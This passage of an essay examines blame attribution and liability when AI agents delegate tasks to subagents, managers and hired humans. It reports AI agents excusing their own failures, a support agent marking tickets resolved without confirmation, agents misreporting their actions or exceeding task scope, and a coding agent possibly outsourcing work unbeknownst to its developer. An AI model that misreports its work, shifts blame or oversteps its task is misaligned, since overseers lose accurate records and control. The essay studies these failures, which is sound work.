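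Many things that no log records influence a human colleague, such as a memory of the same customer from last week or a bad night's sleep. The shop also can't rerun the case from the start, because the customer may already have the money.

A log can even leave it unclear whether an action helped or harmed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves this with an abstract example that can be applied to the shop. Suppose the agent talks to customers by phone, but the log records only the words. The agent transfers customers who sound angry and handles the rest itself, and every refund comes out right. Transferring helps if the angry customers' refunds would have failed without it. But perhaps the agent could have handled everyone, and transferring the calm customers would have made their refunds fail, so transferring harms. Both possibilities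 produce the same log, so collecting more of it wouldn't show which is true.

The shop could find out whether transfers affect results by transferring some customers at random. The transferred customers and the rest would be alike on average, even in their tone of voice, so a lasting difference in results would have to come from the transfers. This is enough to train an agent, which needs to learn how transfers usually turn out. But it doesn't show who caused a particular failure, which is what matters to a colleague facing a warning for it.

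A developer could also test the agent's notes by giving different versions of a made-up case to different colleagues. This treats the choice of colleague as one of the random components that C3 can redraw. But with four versions and four colleagues for each, as in some of C3's tests, judging one decision would take 160 minutes of human work if each refund takes ten minutes.

### Choosing a blame rule

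Even with a complete record, there's more than one sensible way to divide the blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules, mostly from game theory, and concludes that no rule is best, because the properties people might want in a rule conflict with each other.

For example, people might want the total blame not to exceed the loss. They might also want an agent's blame not to rise when the agent changes its behaviour in a way that improves the result. The difference reward broke the first requirement in the receipt example, where it assigned 60 in blame for a loss of 30, and the Shapley value can break the second.

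Suppose the agent can send a colleague either the full case file or a one-line summary. The table gives the value to the shop in each case.

| | Careful colleague | Careless colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 10 | −20 |
| One-line summary | 0 | −16 |

The colleague on duty is careless and never opens the file, so the agent should send the summary. If it sends the file anyway, switching to the summary would add 4 if the agent did so before the colleague became careful and nothing if it did so afterward. Its Shapley blame is the average, 2. If the agent sends the summary, it has nothing to correct while the colleague is careless, but switching to the file would add 10 once the colleague is careful, so its average blame is 5.

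Sending the summary improves the result by 4 but raises the agent's blame from 2 to 5, so an agent trained to minimise its Shapley blame would keep sending a file that nobody reads. The rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose avoids both problems, but it does so by leaving part of the loss unassigned.

All these accountability rules judge agents by results. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a developer could instead judge whether an agent followed the rules it was given. An agent that makes every required check and still falls for a forged receipt would then be blameless. This would protect the agent from bad luck but give it no reason to notice anything those rules left out.

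Their analysis also concerns average performance, while a manager usually wants to know about a single failure, such as a botched refund. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) looks for the causes of particular events within a single run. It differs from earlier work by Friedenberg and Halpern, in which blame depends partly on what an agent believed at the time. On that earlier view, a colleague who had good reason to trust a false note would bear less of the blame for acting on it.

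### Finding the fault in a log

The formal rules need a model of how each choice affects the outcome, and a shop is unlikely to have one. More often, a developer has a log and asks a language model to read it.

Researchers released the first standard test of this approach, Who&When, in 2025. It contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the best method in the original study named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

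If the shop's judge were no better, and erred equally in both directions, it would charge the agent for 53.5% of the failures the agent caused and 46.5% of those the colleague caused. Splitting every loss equally between them, without reading the log, would give nearly the same result.

#### Several right answers

Part of the trouble may be that the test accepts only one answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by just one. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For instance, one might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

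In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them and score a model on how well its ranking matches. On logs from a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random guesses. On shorter logs from automatically built systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guesses. Combining several companies' models gave better results than asking one model several times.

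The researchers conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse at this than they are. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with setting a reward. If three experts can't agree on which step was at fault, any single charge is partly a matter of opinion. They may disagree less about which agent was at fault, since two faulty steps can belong to the same agent. A developer could divide the charge in proportion to the experts' marks, but each expert needed about 31 minutes for a log from the hand-built system, which is about three times as long as a ten-minute refund.

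#### Looking for the error first

Some failures are hard to see in any one agent's work. For example, when a team of coding agents built a language interpreter, most of the tests that only the team failed depended on a connection that no agent had built. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, suggest identifying the error before the agent responsible. Their system takes a list of possible errors, such as departing from the task's requirements, and asks a model whether the whole log supports each one, contradicts it, or leaves it open. It then asks which agent was responsible, but only for the supported errors.

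On Aegis-Bench, a large collection of failed runs, this raised GPT-4.1's score for naming the right agents from 37.5 to 49.5 out of 100. Results on Who&When were mixed. GPT-4.1's score barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 55.6 to 43.3. The method helped more reliably with identifying what had gone wrong than who had done it. Scores for naming both correctly stayed below 8 on both tests without extra training, and reached about 12 at best with it.

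#### Asking the agents themselves

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents that did the work investigate the failure. Each agent reviews its own part of the run, notes anything suspicious about the others, and votes privately on what was at fault. In the full version, agents also read one another's reviews and question each other before voting. The paper compares this method with a single judge that reads the entire log, using three models and three sets of failures.

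The full version did better than the single judge in eight of the nine comparisons. Private votes without the discussion did better than the single judge in all nine, and in eight the difference was too large to attribute to chance. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, private votes identified the planted fault in 67% to 85% of runs, depending on the model, while the single judge identified it in 33% to 54%.

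Discussion made the agents less accurate because they influenced one another. The trading logs contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with results from the future. Agents that voted alone mostly ignored it. After reading that other agents had noticed it, many kept their original suspect but also voted for the analyst who used the feed. That analyst then received as many votes as the real culprit. For two of the three models, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points.

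Where the researchers measured both stages, the private votes used 5 to 23 times as much text as the single judge. On 121 of the Who&When cases, the single judge named the right agent 31% to 41% of the time, while picking an agent at random would have been right about 36% of the time. Private voting raised accuracy to between 48% and 55%, but still blamed the wrong agent in about half of the cases.

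Whom the judge wrongly blames matters as much as how often it errs. One set of failures came from a simulated rehabilitation clinic, where an AI doctor assesses the patient before anyone else acts. When the planted faults involved the doctor, the single judge found the exact set of culprits in at most 2 of 60 trials per model. It typically blamed somebody later in the process or reported no fault. An agent that delegates also acts before its delegate, so a judge that errs this way would tend not to blame the delegating agent. The students in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment likewise mostly punished whoever had made the final choice.

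The clinic also included one human who could cause a fault, a parent who pressed the staff to schedule too many sessions. In the full version of the protocol, agents running on two of the models blamed the parent in 0 of 50 and 5 of 50 trials, while those running on the third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 31 of 50. A judge that overlooks human mistakes would leave an agent with more of the blame, and so discourage it from involving people. But the parent was making an excessive request, not doing delegated work badly, and it would be reasonable to blame the professionals who agreed to it. The result is a reason to test a judge on human mistakes before using it to set rewards, but it is weak evidence of how a judge would treat the shop's colleague.

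### Whether agents excuse themselves

If the agent helps decide who was at fault, any tendency to favour itself would reduce its share of the blame. Three studies from 2026 tested for this tendency, and their results conflict.

Psychologists have long described how people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on the person. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) tested AI models for the same pattern. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or a badly chosen setting. They then showed each account to a model twice, once as its own work and once as another agent's, and made it choose whether to blame the agent or something outside it.

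Half the accounts involved a planning agent and an agent that carried out the plan. In 23% to 31% of these cases, the six models blamed the agent when judging as an observer but excused the same failure when told it was their own. The reverse happened in only 3% to 10%. Since the account was the same both times, the difference must come from the role the model was given. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent for 65% of the failures when judging as an observer, but for 45% when told the work was its own.

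The other half involved an agent and a human user, and the models mostly blamed the agent from either point of view. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94% of cases. It might therefore judge agents that work with people harshly, although the human in these accounts had given the instructions and was not a delegate.

In September, Arslan reported what at first looked like much stronger self-excusing. Six agents ran a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to stocking a shop, and a program planted a defect at one of the first five steps. When each agent belonged to a different company, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini correctly traced 37.2% of the defects that began at another company, but 6.1% of those that began at their own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

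The gap came from the agents' positions. An agent at the step where a defect enters finds the defect in the material it receives, so it suspects an earlier step. Arslan checked this by putting all six agents in one company, so there was no other company to blame. Accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where in the chain the defect was. Accuracy at the same positions was much the same with three companies, so an agent's company made no difference once position was held fixed.

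*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents with 764 people in a two-player game. Each pair chose how much risk to take for a larger reward and shared the result equally. Afterwards, each player rated their own responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. People claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for losses. The agents' gap was 0.031, so they favoured themselves in the same way but less than half as much. When a pair lost, the partner who had taken more risk accepted more of the blame, but this pattern was weaker among the agents. All the agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and played only against each other.

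The studies tested different things, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. Arslan's agents were looking for a real defect, and their mistakes had a simpler explanation than self-interest. Li and colleagues removed the evidence that could settle the question, which made any bias most likely to appear. Only the role changed, so position can't explain their result. But a model told to defend or audit a piece of work may be acting as the developer seems to want. Okada and colleagues avoided this problem by having agents judge results they had helped produce, and found only a small bias. Models probably favour themselves somewhat when the facts are unclear, but ordinary errors seem to matter more when there is a real defect to find.

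None of these agents lost anything by accepting blame. An agent whose training reward depended on the verdict would have a reason to shift the blame, but none of the three studies tested what such an agent would learn.

A judge that reads agents' reports can adopt their conclusions. Arslan used a separate model as the judge, gave it the six agents' reports and asked where the defect had entered. In 95% of runs, it chose a step that one of the agents had already named. In runs where none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had named the right step, the judge found that step only 4.1% of the time when it read the reports, compared with 60.3% when it read the original documents.

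Deleting the line in each report where the agent guesses the failure's origin raised that 4.1% to 45.2%. But when one of the agents had guessed right, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. A developer who trusts the agents' guesses might therefore keep the line. If an agent's reward depends on the verdict, however, its past accuracy is weak evidence that its guesses will stay honest. It is safer for the judge to examine the original records before seeing whom the agent blames.

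## How agent software records authority, cost and responsibility

A judge can examine only what the agent software has saved. When a refund request passes from a customer to an orchestrator, a subagent and a manager, the shop may later want to know who asked for each step, who had authority to order it, who carried it out and who paid. Agent software usually records who asked and who acted, but often records little about who had authority. It also measures computing use far more carefully than people's time.

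### One refund, step by step

OpenAI's current developer guide to subagents describes a log in which every item carries an agent's name and each message also lists its author and recipient. The orchestrator, named "/root", can start subagents, which can start more. Each subagent's name shows its place in the tree, such as "/root/payments". The system has no built-in action for reaching a person. A developer can add one as a tool, but the developer's own software then has to deliver the question and return the answer.

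Here is how the office chair refund might look if the shop used this system.

| Step | What the log shows | What the shop can easily lose |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | The text of the request | Whether this person bought the chair |
| The orchestrator starts a subagent to check the payment | Both agents' names and the time order | The wording of the task |
| The subagent looks up the old card | The tool, the search and the agent that made it | Whether anybody meant this agent to have that tool |
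| The subagent asks the refunds manager about paying into a bank account | The question | What else the manager could see |
| The manager agrees | The text that the shop's software returns | Who answered, with what authority, and how long it took |
| The orchestrator pays | The payment and its result | Which answer the orchestrator relied on |

The shop can't read the task an orchestrator gives a new subagent because OpenAI encrypts the messages agents send each other. It can see that one agent started another, but not whether the order was to check the payment or to get the refund through. If the subagent goes too far, the shop can't tell from those entries whether it disobeyed or followed a bad order. Applying Dayan and Hinton's rule, which penalizes managers for bad orders and workers for disobedience, would require that information. The shop could tell the orchestrator to repeat each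 task in its readable output, but it would then be relying on the orchestrator's account of its own orders.

Authority is hard to trace because every agent in the tree has the same tools. If the orchestrator can issue refunds, so can the subagent it started to look up a card. The shop can still restrict refunds to the orchestrator, because the shop's own software runs the tool calls and can refuse a refund request from any other agent.

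The manager appears in the log only as the output of a tool. This format works well between programs. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers. But a manager also has a name, a spending limit and a queue of other work, and the log includes these only if the shop's developers add them.

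OpenAI's sample programs print one total for the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used by the whole response. The shop can see how many tokens the refund used, but can't easily tell which agent's decision made the total high.

Zhang has published a common format for recording such runs, with entries for starting a subagent, delegating, sending messages, using tools, returning results and stopping. A shared format would make systems easier to compare, but someone still has to enter the time the manager spent.

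Records can be better when the work is easy to check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Each agent also had its own branch of the project's files, so the record of who had written what didn't depend only on the agents' notes. A program checked every step of each proof, so a faulty proof failed regardless of what its author claimed, but no program can check in the same way whether a customer deserves an exception.

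### Whose instructions count

An instruction's sender matters because developers want models to obey some senders and not others. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. When Claude orchestrates subagents, it acts as the operator or user (or both) for each of them. The shop's agent is therefore a principal to its subagents in Anthropic's sense, though the work should still serve the shop.

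The subagents' output has less authority. The orchestrator should treat it like a document or a search result, and any instructions in it as information, not commands. If the payments subagent returns "The manager has approved this, so pay now", the orchestrator doesn't have to pay, and can check the reported approval against the manager's own reply.

Anthropic puts tool results in the same class, so the manager's reply, which reaches the agent through a tool, has no special authority just because a manager wrote it. The shop should state in its instructions that answers from this tool carry the manager's authority, and up to what amount. Otherwise a cautious agent might ignore a real approval, and a careless one might accept approval from anybody who can write to that channel.

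OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level so that the model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post by thezvi, gives the order in an earlier version of the spec as platform, developer, user, guideline and, at the bottom, untrusted text. If a subagent's report counts as untrusted text, it has about the same standing as under Anthropic's rules.

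It's less clear how far an OpenAI subagent must follow an orchestrator's orders. OpenAI automatically adds instructions, which developers can't edit, telling every subagent that messages will be labelled with their sender and that all the agents are equally capable and share the same tools. The instructions don't assign the sender an authority level.

These rules can affect how often an agent turns to people, even if delegation isn't scored. *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training, according to Askell and Carlsmith. It lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as annoying behaviour, which discourages needless questions much as a small penalty would. It also warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, so a model trained on it should have some reason to stop before taking them.

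A scaffold can also determine whom an agent consults before training has any influence. Martin's team told the helper agents to check unclear tasks with the lead agent, so their questions went to another AI. No researcher steered the work, and the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

### Metered tokens and unmetered minutes

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists developer prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the shop's agent costs $0.60 if it reads 60,000 tokens and writes 3,000 to settle a difficult refund, and $0.10 if it reads 10,000 and writes 500 before transferring the customer to a colleague. But the colleague then spends 20 minutes on the case, which costs the shop $8 at a wage of $24 an hour.

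The transfer lowers the computing bill by $0.50 but raises the total cost by $7.50. It may still be worthwhile if the colleague is much more likely to get the refund right, but the bill provides no evidence of that.

Like a vendor's price list, the bill affects the agent only if it influences training, the choice of model or the agent's instructions. In each case it would favour early transfers. The instructions are easy to change. OpenAI's guide includes a sample sentence instructing the model to delegate only on request and another instructing it to delegate proactively.

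It is unclear how often companies use such records in training. Zhang notes that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how their agents work in parallel, but doesn't disclose whether the agents learned to coordinate through reinforcement learning.

Cost records that leave out people's time can also hide the benefit of not using people. Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The later team used a third as many tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at the list price for Fable 5.2. Comparing token counts shows only part of the saving because it omits the researcher's work, and the hours the researcher worked can't be worked out from the 11 days of elapsed time.

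### What an approval records

Asking a person for approval takes less time than handing them the task, but it can shift more responsibility to them. Suppose a manager approves the prompt "Refund $180 to the customer's bank account?" The account is in someone else's name, and the agent had that information but left it out of the prompt. The log shows an approval from someone with the right authority, so a judge who reads only the log could easily blame the manager.

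How the shop assigns that blame affects what the agent puts in the summary. Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds, of which 80 are right. The manager approves all of them after reading a short summary, but blocks half of the wrong ones after reading a full summary. On the scale used earlier, a right refund is worth 10 and a wrong one loses 20, and a blocked refund counts as 0. The short summary is therefore worth 4 per case to the shop, and the full one is worth 6. If approval clears the agent of blame, the agent scores 8 per case with either summary, so even a tiny penalty for length would teach it to write the short one. If the agent keeps the blame after approval, the full summary raises its score by 2 per case, the same as the shop's gain.

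The log should record exactly what the manager saw as well as the time of the click. The developer could then at least count errors against the agent when they were not visible in its summary.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting low-risk steps run without interruption and, when the system is uncertain, requiring the person to give a reason or intervene directly. This is meant to keep people from approving prompts out of habit. It seems sensible, but it depends on the system recognising its own uncertainty, which many models do badly.

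Martin's team used software for the routine checks instead. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Managers didn't have to review each command, and the checks produced no approvals that could shift blame to them. These checks suit a team isolated from the internet better than a shop, where a safe command can still send a payment to the wrong customer.

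### What users complain about

In an October 2026 study, Mittal and colleagues examined how delegation fails from the point of view of the person who handed over the work. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They read a sample by hand, built a list of 23 kinds of failure with help from a language model, and used GPT-5.1 to look for these failures in all the posts. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

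| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the user expected | 9.1% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |

When the researchers checked the model against human readers, it was nearly always right about the failures it flagged but missed about a third of the others. A bigger problem is that people post about what annoys or surprises them, so the researchers also showed 73 experienced users short scenarios covering five kinds of failure each and asked whether they had experienced them. The share of users who had experienced a failure had almost no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit. The most widely experienced failure was giving way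 to the user against the evidence, which 15 of the 17 people asked about it had seen, though it made up only 1.4% of the failures reported on Reddit. These rates are rough too, because only 14 to 17 people were asked about each failure, and the participants were mostly software engineers and researchers.

Users reported 276 cases in which an agent took a serious step without asking, and 81 in which it asked needlessly. They also rated needless questions among the least serious failures. Few people would write a post about one unnecessary question, so this doesn't show that agents ask too seldom. But agents trained on complaints like these would probably learn to ask more. Only 42 reports concerned agents that started unnecessary subagents or gave them too much power, a failure that participants rated as fairly serious and hard to notice.

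Some users didn't seem to count their own time either when they rated failures. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the repair by hand, then rated the failure "slightly serious" and expected to delegate again. A developer who relied on such ratings would miss much of the work that failures cause.

One post describes a company that judged its support agent by how fast it resolved tickets, which is almost exactly the incentive that a price per resolution creates. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This is a single anecdote, and a post can't establish how the agent came to do this.

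Mittal and colleagues argue that longer logs won't solve these problems. A raw log lists actions in order, so the user has to work out which part of the task each one served. They propose grouping the actions under the user's goals and showing evidence produced by the system, such as screenshots, so users don't have to rely on the agent's own report. A misleading report especially damages an accountability rule, because the agent can improve its score by changing the record instead of the work.

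### A proposal for contracts along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose that a delegator should pass on, along with the task, the authority to do it, responsibility and accountability for it, a clear role with limits, the task's purpose, and some way for the parties to trust each other. The authority should shrink with each delegation. An agent that needs a card payment looked up would give its subagent permission to read that payment and nothing else. OpenAI's system, by contrast, uses shared tools.

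Tomašev and colleagues begin with *contract-first decomposition*, under which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result. Otherwise, it must split the task into smaller pieces until each can be suitably checked. For example, the shop's agent could ask a courier for a photograph of the chair's leg and serial number, but it would have more trouble asking someone to decide whether a customer is honest. The plan allows for human judges and reserves some parts of a task for human judgement, but the rule still makes routine work easier to delegate than the judgement for which people are often most useful.

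A third party or a program would then hold the payment in escrow until the delegator confirms the result. The delegate would also put down a deposit. To dispute the work, the delegator would have to put down a matching deposit within a set period. If no automatic check settles the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents would decide who loses money. Errors found later would damage the delegate's reputation. The contract should also compensate the delegate for cancelled tasks and give it a right to renegotiate when circumstances change.

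Each party is responsible to the one that delegated the work to it, under the contract between them. If the shop delegates to its agent and the agent hires the courier, the shop holds the agent responsible for a useless photograph, and the agent seeks compensation from the courier. The agent can't avoid responsibility by blaming the courier. It has to give the shop its own work and signed evidence that it checked the courier's, and the shop checks both.

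In a long chain, a user can't reasonably inspect every contractor's contractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, with no right to pass it on, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

That choice could itself lead agents to send work to people. The subagent described earlier, which gets 85% of refunds right, scores 4.5 for the shop's agent if the shop's agent accepts full liability. If a manager's approval removes that liability, the score rises to 7.5 before deducting anything for the manager's time. The agent would then ask for approval every time unless asking lowered the score by more than 3, even if the manager approved everything without reading it. A firebreak works better if approval authorizes the agent to continue but leaves it answerable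 for the result.

Existing standards for connecting agents support only parts of this plan. According to Tomašev and colleagues, MCP, which connects models to tools and data, has no mechanism for liability. A2A, which lets agents send each other tasks, accepts a task marked as complete without further proof. AP2, which handles payments, can cap what an agent spends but can't hold the money until somebody checks the work.

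The paper proposes a design but does not test whether agents would delegate better under it. The Fermat project succeeded while following something like the paper's first rule, since a program could verify every piece of work. But the project's agents had no contracts, deposits or liability, so its success is not evidence for the rest of the design.

### Full or shared liability

A delegator with full liability has a blame share of one. However, the right to seek compensation can lower that share if the developer counts recovered money in the agent's score. Transferring a refund to the colleague who gets 70% of them right is worth 0 to the shop on average, while the agent's own work is worth 4. If the agent recovers three quarters of each loss from that colleague, a transfer scores 4.5, so the agent prefers it to doing the work itself.

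Whether this harms the shop depends on whether the delegate can set a price. An independent contractor who expected to pay three quarters of each loss would want an extra 4.5 per case to cover it. That would bring the agent's score for the transfer back to 0, which is the transfer's value to the shop. A colleague on a fixed wage can't charge extra and may not be able to refuse, so the agent would gain by passing risk on to the colleague.

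Sharing liability gives the delegate, as well as the agent, a reason to take care. But if the agent bears only half of the loss, it will delegate to anyone who gets more than 75% of refunds right, when the shop would want at least 83%. The case for sharing is weak between AI agents, because their penalties are in reward points and both can be penalized for the full loss. It is stronger when the liability is in money and one of the parties is a person, because full payment from both would collect the loss twice.

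Full liability can teach an agent to avoid managers who make worse decisions than it does. This happens if the developer counts a loss against the agent even when the manager saw all the facts, overruled the agent's sound advice and ordered a refund that turned out to be wrong. Avoiding those managers may save the shop money on average, but the shop may still want them to decide, because the manager, not the agent, answers for the budget. Scoring the agent on results can't protect the manager's right to decide, so the shop has to protect it in the software, by making the payment tool block any refund over the agent's limit until the manager has approved it.

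## Pay, effort and liability when the delegate is a person

A developer can penalise an AI delegate for any loss, because the penalty is only a number. A person needs to be paid, can be careless without anyone noticing, and can be taken to court. These differences affect whether an organisation wants people in the chain of delegation, and therefore how its agents learn to use them.

### Hiring a person through RentAHuman

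RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs such as taking photographs or collecting parcels. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built it in a day and a half and launched it in February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

Suppose the shop's agent wants a photograph of the office chair's damaged leg. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a copy of the company's instructions for developers, shows how the agent could get one. It can open an account with only a name and an email address, or link itself to a human operator's account. It can then post the job for anyone to apply, or search for a worker by skill and price and make them an offer. If it makes a direct offer, it specifies what counts as completion. With a standard account, somebody pays in advance and the platform holds the money in escrow.

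The worker sends proof, usually a photograph marked with its time or place. The agent or its operator checks the proof against the task and releases the money. If the poster of a direct offer does nothing, the platform pays the worker automatically. In the company's example, this happens two days after the deadline. If the poster disputes the work, the platform freezes the money until an administrator decides.

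The agent that set the task may therefore also be the first to judge it. A worker who loses a dispute is not paid for the work. But the escrow covers only the fee, so if a misleading photograph leads to a wrong refund, the shop bears the loss, which is much larger than the fee.

Open jobs can protect workers less. For some that collect photographs or videos, people upload their files immediately instead of applying first. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe applying for a different open job, which offered to pay people to follow an Instagram page. One of them followed the page and sent a screenshot with the application, but the poster never accepted it or paid. This shows how a worker can finish a job before anybody owes them anything, though one attempt can't show how common that is.

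#### Registrations and finished jobs

In December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles. In March, Becher reported about 590,000 workers but only 11,300 open jobs, and Tani put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500.

Even 11,300 is probably too high. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every publicly visible listing on 20 February and found 303. A single listing can offer places to up to 500 workers. Together, the 303 listings offered 12,049 places, exactly the number the site's homepage gave for "total bounties". The March figure is probably a count of places too.

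Of the 303 listings, 168 were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned, 37 completed and 9 partly filled. The median pay was $25 per worker and the median listing had 29 applications, but by the researchers' count, posters had filled only 0.8% of the places. The "completed" label may be unreliable, because 35 of the 37 completed listings had no filled places. These figures cover the site's first weeks, so they don't contradict Tani's later total, but that total comes from the company.

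Little had changed by October, when Pérez Colomé (2026) called the site's success "symbolic for now" in *Hire a human*, an article in El País. Only about half of the jobs needed a human body.

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for misuse. Each classified all the listings independently, and they agreed well. The largest group of suspicious jobs, with 12 listings, involved gathering or checking information about places or people. Another 8 involved creating accounts for fraud, and smaller groups involved impersonation, fake social-media support, abuse of referral bonuses and getting past login checks. The groups total 35 listings, but the researchers count 51 abusive listings when testing filters, so the share is somewhere between 12% and 17%. Seven simple rules caught all 51 with one false alarm, but they would probably do worse on new listings because the researchers wrote them after studying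 these ones.

#### Jobs that agents choose

The jobs relevant to studying how agents route work are the ones an agent chose to give to a person, and these are hard to find in the data.

In October, a worker in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site, had the idea and paid for it. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, examined 779 listings and found that 676 were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other".

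Nobody can check those labels from the public data, and the earlier study gives a reason to distrust them. In February, 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for software, yet nearly all of them were labelled "human". But even when software posts a listing, an agent may not have decided to use a person. Seven listings came from an automated service that had workers telephone an organisation and report the answers to a program, and presumably somebody had designed that service to use people.

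The listings most likely to reflect an agent's own choice are seven for programming and design work, posted by an account called "Cursor Agent" that is apparently connected to a coding tool. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant may have outsourced parts of its job without the developer knowing, but they say they can't rule out a human behind the account. Even if the agent did choose, nothing links the choice to a reward, so RentAHuman shows that agents can hire people but not that any accountability rule leads them to.

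### Who answers for a harmful errand

Suppose the shop tells its agent to collect a chair that a customer never sent back. The agent hires a courier, gives the wrong address, and says the owner has agreed. The courier takes a stranger's chair from a porch. The shop, the agent and the courier each contributed to what looks like a theft, but perhaps none of them committed one.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, works through cases of this kind under UK law, and some of the answers are settled. A court can't convict the agent, because software isn't a legal person. The courier honestly believed that the owner had agreed, and so lacks the guilty intent the crime requires. The shop didn't intend to take a stranger's chair either.

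The answer changes if a manager at the shop planned the theft. The law then treats the courier as an *innocent agent*, someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for another person, and the manager is guilty as if they had taken the chair themselves. In an old English case, Saunders gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. A courier who knew the essential facts and helped anyway could be guilty as an accessory, even if whoever set the task could not be convicted.

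Two rules in Krook's account are out of date. Krook writes that a user who joins in one crime can be guilty of a further crime they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in R v Jogee (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. Krook also suggests that people who help mostly avoid liability if the crime never happens, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence to encourage or assist a crime even if nobody commits it.

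Krook argues that there is a *responsibility gap*, in which harm occurs and nobody is liable for it. Across five scenarios with four parties each, Krook finds one party clearly liable, ten who might be, depending on what they knew or intended, and nine who are not. The count is less alarming than it may seem, because five of the nine are the AI agent in each scenario, which no court could convict. The scenarios are also hypothetical, so the count doesn't measure how often real harm would go unpunished.

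Krook proposes *strict liability* (liability without proof of intent or carelessness) for users and workers when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose agents endanger society at large. For users, this would work much like a blame share of one and give them a reason to watch what their agents ask of people. It's harder to justify for workers, because the courier sees one errand out of many and has the least chance of discovering its purpose.

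The civil questions are more open. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, asks who has hired the worker, since an agent can't be a party to a contract. The hiring party could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the website, and an unpaid worker needs to know which one to sue.

The commentary also discusses whether such workers are employees. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their work. Courts elsewhere have reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. An agent that specifies every detail of a job strengthens the case for treating the person as an employee. Employment status also affects liability, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, but not for harm caused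 by independent contractors. A shop that hires the courier as a contractor may therefore bear much less of the loss when the courier makes a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

A person can also be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The person takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

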